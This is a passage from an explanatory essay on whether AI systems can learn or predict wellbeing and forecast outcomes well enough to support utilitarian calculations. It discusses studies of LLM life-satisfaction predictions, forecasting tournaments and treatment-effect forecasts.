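Optimists can point out that learned scores solve a problem the early programs could not. Rzepka and Araki's program counted words, and JEREMY had no information about the acts it compared. A learned model can score a new situation from an ordinary description, and researchers can check its scores against judgments left out of its training. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) applies this kind of check to people's views about who should receive donor hearts. It estimated each person's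 utility function, then tested whether the function predicted that person's answers to ten more random questions. A simple weighted sum was highly accurate when it gave the two options very different scores.

People can also decide whose judgments a model should learn. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Because another language model played the citizens, this shows that the method can change a model's choices but not that the public would approve of them. The model was also trained on vote shares, which leave out how strongly each citizen cares.

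The optimists' best argument is that a machine may not need separate utilities for each person. Fay's neighbours could rank whole outcomes for the town, such as a cheap, noisy depot or an expensive, quiet one. A model trained on many such rankings would learn the value of each outcome directly. It would not need a unit of pleasure or a rule for comparing Ann's utility with Bob's, because the people ranking the outcomes would already have weighed the gains and losses. A ranking is enough to choose between outcomes that are known in advance, and rankings of gambles could provide the information needed to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

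This might well be useful to Fay, but it learns people's opinions about total utility instead of calculating it. If the neighbours care about equality for its own sake, or pay too little attention to large numbers, the model's rankings will reflect that. A model trained on the rankings of Bentham's contemporaries would probably have reproduced their condemnation of sex between men, a condemnation his own method led him to reject.

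## Can AI predict wellbeing and outcomes well enough to fill in the sum?

To calculate total utility instead of learning people's opinions about it, Fay would need to know how well off each person would be in each outcome and how likely a given act is to lead to that outcome. JEREMY's user had to supply both. AI systems can now predict both to some extent. In this section, utility means the life satisfaction people report in surveys, except in the work on tweets, where it means momentary happiness.

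### Scoring words

In *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network* (2011), Dodds, Harris and colleagues estimated a population's happiness from Twitter. They called their method a text-based hedonometer, a name that echoes Edgeworth's imagined instrument. They merged the 5,000 most common words from each of four sources (Twitter, books, song lyrics and the New York Times) into a list of 10,222 words. For each word, they collected 50 ratings, from 1 to 9, of how it made people feel. "Laughter" averaged 8.50, "food" 7.44, "greed" 3.06 and "terrorist" 1.30.

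A text's happiness is the average score of its rated words, counting each word as often as it appears. If a text contains "laughter" three times, "greed" once and no other rated words, it scores (3 × 8.50 + 3.06) / 4 = 7.14.

The team applied this formula to nearly 4.6 billion tweets. Tweets seem to follow what people are doing, since the word "breakfast" peaks between 8 and 9 in the morning. But the formula ignores word order, so "laughter without greed" and "greed without laughter" get the same score. Dodds and colleagues acknowledge that Twitter users are not typical of the population, and they gave a newspaper's tweets the same weight as a person's. A rise in the average might mean only that happy people posted more often.

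### Predicting survey answers

A language model can predict a person's life satisfaction from a description of them. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested four models on the World Values Survey, which asks people about their lives and opinions. They gave the models details such as age, income, health and sense of freedom for 1,000 people from each of 64 countries, and asked how satisfied each person was with life.

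The predictions were wrong by 1.57 points on average for the best two models and 1.80 for the worst. An ordinary regression was wrong by 1.37 points, though it had the advantage of being fitted to the answers of 80% of the sample. Still, the models' extra error of up to 0.43 points is almost as large as the 0.46 points that HM Treasury lists for unemployment.

The models did worst for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below. They also did worse in poorer countries with less internet access, probably because their training data contained less text from those places. After allowing for individual characteristics, the countries' actual averages ranged from 2.1 points below the American average to 1.0 above it, but the models put most countries within half a point of it. A utilitarian trying to relieve misery would therefore get the least reliable predictions about the people who most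 need help.

The models also gave too little weight to income and perceived freedom as correlates of life satisfaction, and too much to unemployment and poor health. A council that relied on the models to choose between job programmes and loneliness programmes might overvalue the job programmes.

Correcting such errors is not simple. Claude 3.5 Haiku had predicted that people in four African countries were at least as satisfied with their lives as similar Americans, when they were much less satisfied. When the researchers told the model that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa, the error shrank but did not disappear. The model's predictions for Latin America also changed, although the researchers had not mentioned that region.

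Pataranutaporn and colleagues think the models rely on similarity of wording instead of understanding. In one experiment, they gave the models fake research papers claiming, for example, that listening to unicorn voices makes people more satisfied and having a dinosaur companion makes them less satisfied. For activities in between, such as keeping a dragon as a pet, the predictions of three of the four models shifted gradually from one extreme to the other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who knew nothing else about dragons might also guess that they were more like dinosaurs than like voices.

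### Types of people and individuals

Those four models are now old. In September 2026, Nattavudh Powdthavee, who co-wrote that study, tested six newer ones on 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) found that the models predicted average differences in wellbeing between income levels fairly closely. People's answers rose by 0.217 points for each step up a ten-step income scale, and the models' predictions rose by 0.239 to 0.284.

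The earlier models had underestimated the effect of income, but the two studies measured different things. The 2025 comparison held health, education and other characteristics fixed, while the 2026 slopes were based on differences between richer and poorer people without those controls. A model that overweights education, for example, could overestimate the difference between rich and poor people even if it underweights income itself.

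The newer models were much less accurate about how much people differ. The standard deviation of people's answers within an income group averaged 2.17 points. For the models' predictions, it was between 0.86 and 1.64, or 24% to 60% too low.

Some of this compression is a normal result of minimizing average squared error. If half the people with a certain profile answer 4 and half answer 8, predicting 6 for everyone minimizes that error, but the predictions have no spread. Powdthavee found that ordinary regressions also understated the spread.

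Differences between people of the same type do not matter if an act helps them all equally, because the total gain is the average gain times the number of people. They matter when the gain depends on how satisfied each person already is. Suppose a council has five places on a support programme that moves anyone with a satisfaction score below 6 halfway to 6 and does nothing for anyone else. A model uses only people's jobs and correctly predicts the average score for each job.

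| | Actual satisfaction | Predicted satisfaction | Actual gain each | Predicted gain each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 warehouse workers | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 other warehouse workers | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 bus drivers | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Using the predictions, the council would give the places to five bus drivers, who would gain 5 points in total, while the five unhappy warehouse workers would have gained 10. The predictions are right about both types of worker but do not identify which warehouse workers are unhappy. The council could find out by asking each warehouse worker one question.

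A model could help the council decide whom to ask. In the survey, satisfaction varied more among poor people than among rich people, and all six models reproduced this pattern. Their predictions also broadly identified the income groups in which very low satisfaction was most common, though the predicted rates were often wrong. More detailed descriptions of each person would probably help too, but collecting them might take longer than asking the person how satisfied they are.

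### What a perfect prediction would copy

Even if a model predicted every survey answer correctly, its predictions would be no easier to add up than the answers themselves. The steps on the scale might still be unequal, and Ann and Bob might still use it differently.

A model would also copy errors in the data. In the Iraqi part of the World Values Survey, many people's recorded life satisfaction is nearly identical to their recorded income position. Powdthavee excludes Iraq as an outlier from the main comparison between countries. If the match is a recording error, a model would score higher by reproducing it than by predicting how satisfied Iraqis really are.

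### Forecasting events

The other input is the probability of each outcome. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 1.25 points in the spring and about 20 a year earlier. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a 61% probability would lead one who gave it 50% by about 20 points.

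Individual professionals still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 bots did about 12 points worse than the professionals. But a team of the best bots now forecasts about as well as some of the best people. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from another comparison, this one with superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

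Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an obvious interest in the answer, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* says that language models have not equalled superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. The company also objects, fairly, that Metaculus asks only short-term questions. All the spring questions, for example, were due to be settled between January and May 2026, including one on how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

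Manifund's funding proposal, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, distinguishes forecasts of the state of the world from forecasts of an act's impact, which is the difference between what would happen with the act and what would happen without it. Fay can check a forecast of next year's unemployment by waiting a year, but she can't check a forecast of how much her new bus depot will reduce unemployment that way, because nobody will see what would have happened in the town without the depot.

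A forecaster can be good at the first kind of forecast without being good at the second. Metaculus told its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for predicting unemployment, but a forecaster who predicted 5% unemployment with or without the depot could be very accurate and still not help Fay decide whether to build it.

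### Forecasting the effects of acts

Predictions of life satisfaction don't directly measure how much an action would change it. In a follow-up experiment, Powdthavee changed only the income position in people's profiles, and Claude Sonnet 5 raised its prediction by 0.154 points per step. Its predictions for people with different actual incomes differed by 0.262 points per step. Much of the larger figure presumably reflects other advantages that richer people have, such as better education, which a cash grant might not bring. Even the smaller figure measures a change in the model's prediction, which may differ from the effect of the money itself.

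Realistic simulated answers are weak evidence that a model can predict outcomes. Powdthavee summarises Li and Ji's *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) as finding that how realistic a model's simulated data look is only weakly related to how accurately it estimates treatment effects.

Researchers can test predictions of impact against experiments in which chance decides who receives a treatment. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (November 2026), the economist Vivalt gave six language models the published plans of recent studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them to predict the results. The studies covered subjects such as AI tutoring, help for job seekers and whether conversations with an AI reduce loneliness. The models had no internet access, and Vivalt used only papers whose results came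 out after the models' training data ended.

The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions about 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. In the papers where Vivalt could estimate chance variation in the study results, it accounted for more than a third of the model's squared error.

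The models also gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty, which a utilitarian needs to compare risky acts. For each effect, they gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time. Five of the six models' ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider.

This is impressive, but a close decision needs more precision. The council's loneliness programme led its jobs programme by 105 WELLBYs to 92. If the standard deviation of life satisfaction is 2 points, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 0.11 points. For the 150 people in the loneliness programme, that comes to about 16 WELLBYs, more than the lead of 13. The council's existing estimates may be no better, so an AI forecast could still be useful, especially if one programme is far ahead.

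Vivalt warns that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast, and forecasts were generally more accurate for studies with longer descriptions. The analysis also includes only questions whose answers could be matched closely to a reported result. Forecasts of a study's results may also miss effects on people outside the study. If a programme helps Ann get a job that Bob would otherwise have got, comparing participants with similar people who were left out could count her gain but miss his loss.

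### From months to decades

Most of these forecasts concern effects that researchers could measure within a few years, while the consequences of an act may continue for generations. Few people have checked how quickly accuracy declines over longer periods. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports that the great majority of technology forecasts look only three to five years ahead, and that assessments of long-term accuracy are "almost non-existent". One assessment it describes counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the time horizon, so an event predicted to happen in 20 years could happen anywhere from 14 to 26 years after the forecast.

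There is even less evidence about impacts. *Using RCTs to Estimate Long-Run Impacts in Development Economics* finds that several experiments in poor countries had large long-run benefits, but that researchers have followed up relatively few for long enough to know whether they had such benefits.

Instead of waiting to measure a programme's late effects, economists can predict them from early ones. Suppose a tutoring programme raises test scores by 5 points. If older records show that each extra point goes with £100 more in yearly earnings as an adult, economists can predict a gain of £500 a year. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tried this approach on nine experiments with known long-run results and found that its estimates tended to be too low. In the tutoring example, this could happen if the programme also made children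 more confident, and that confidence raised their later earnings but not their test scores.

Small errors can also grow when a method uses its predictions for one period to make predictions for the next, as *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes. Suppose 90% of a programme's benefit lasts from each year to the next, but a model assumes 95%. Its estimate of the remaining benefit is about 6% too high after one year and almost three times the true figure after 20 years.

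*Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (2024) points out that the factors that determine how well a treatment works may change after the study period. A job programme that worked during a recession might achieve little when employers are short of staff, so a forecast for 2046 would have to predict which condition will hold.

A forecaster can allow for this uncertainty by giving distant forecasts less weight. Suppose programmes of a certain kind have effects that average zero, with a variance of 4, and a forecast says that one of them will be worth 6 points. If the forecast is unbiased and the errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

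6 × 4 / (4 + variance of the forecast's error)

For the same forecast, the best estimate is 4 points if the error has a variance of 2 for effects next year, but only 1 point if it has a variance of 20 for effects in 20 years. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* applies this kind of model to statistical forecasts of long-run experimental results. It finds that the error grows only gradually, but that extrapolating this growth still greatly reduces the expected value of distant effects.

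This is a reasonable way to treat an unreliable forecast, but it doesn't make the distant effects any smaller. For example, the dispute about whether bednet charities do good by increasing the population concerns effects on later generations that no experiment has measured.

AI forecasters are improving quickly and may prove much better than people at long-range predictions. Testing this will be slow, because a model's training data may include any result published before its training ended. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge ends in April 2026, so a fair test of its 20-year forecasts would have to run until 2046. Researchers could instead train a model only on old texts and ask it about the decades since. That would give them plenty of events to ask about, but very few experiments that lasted long enough to show what an act caused.
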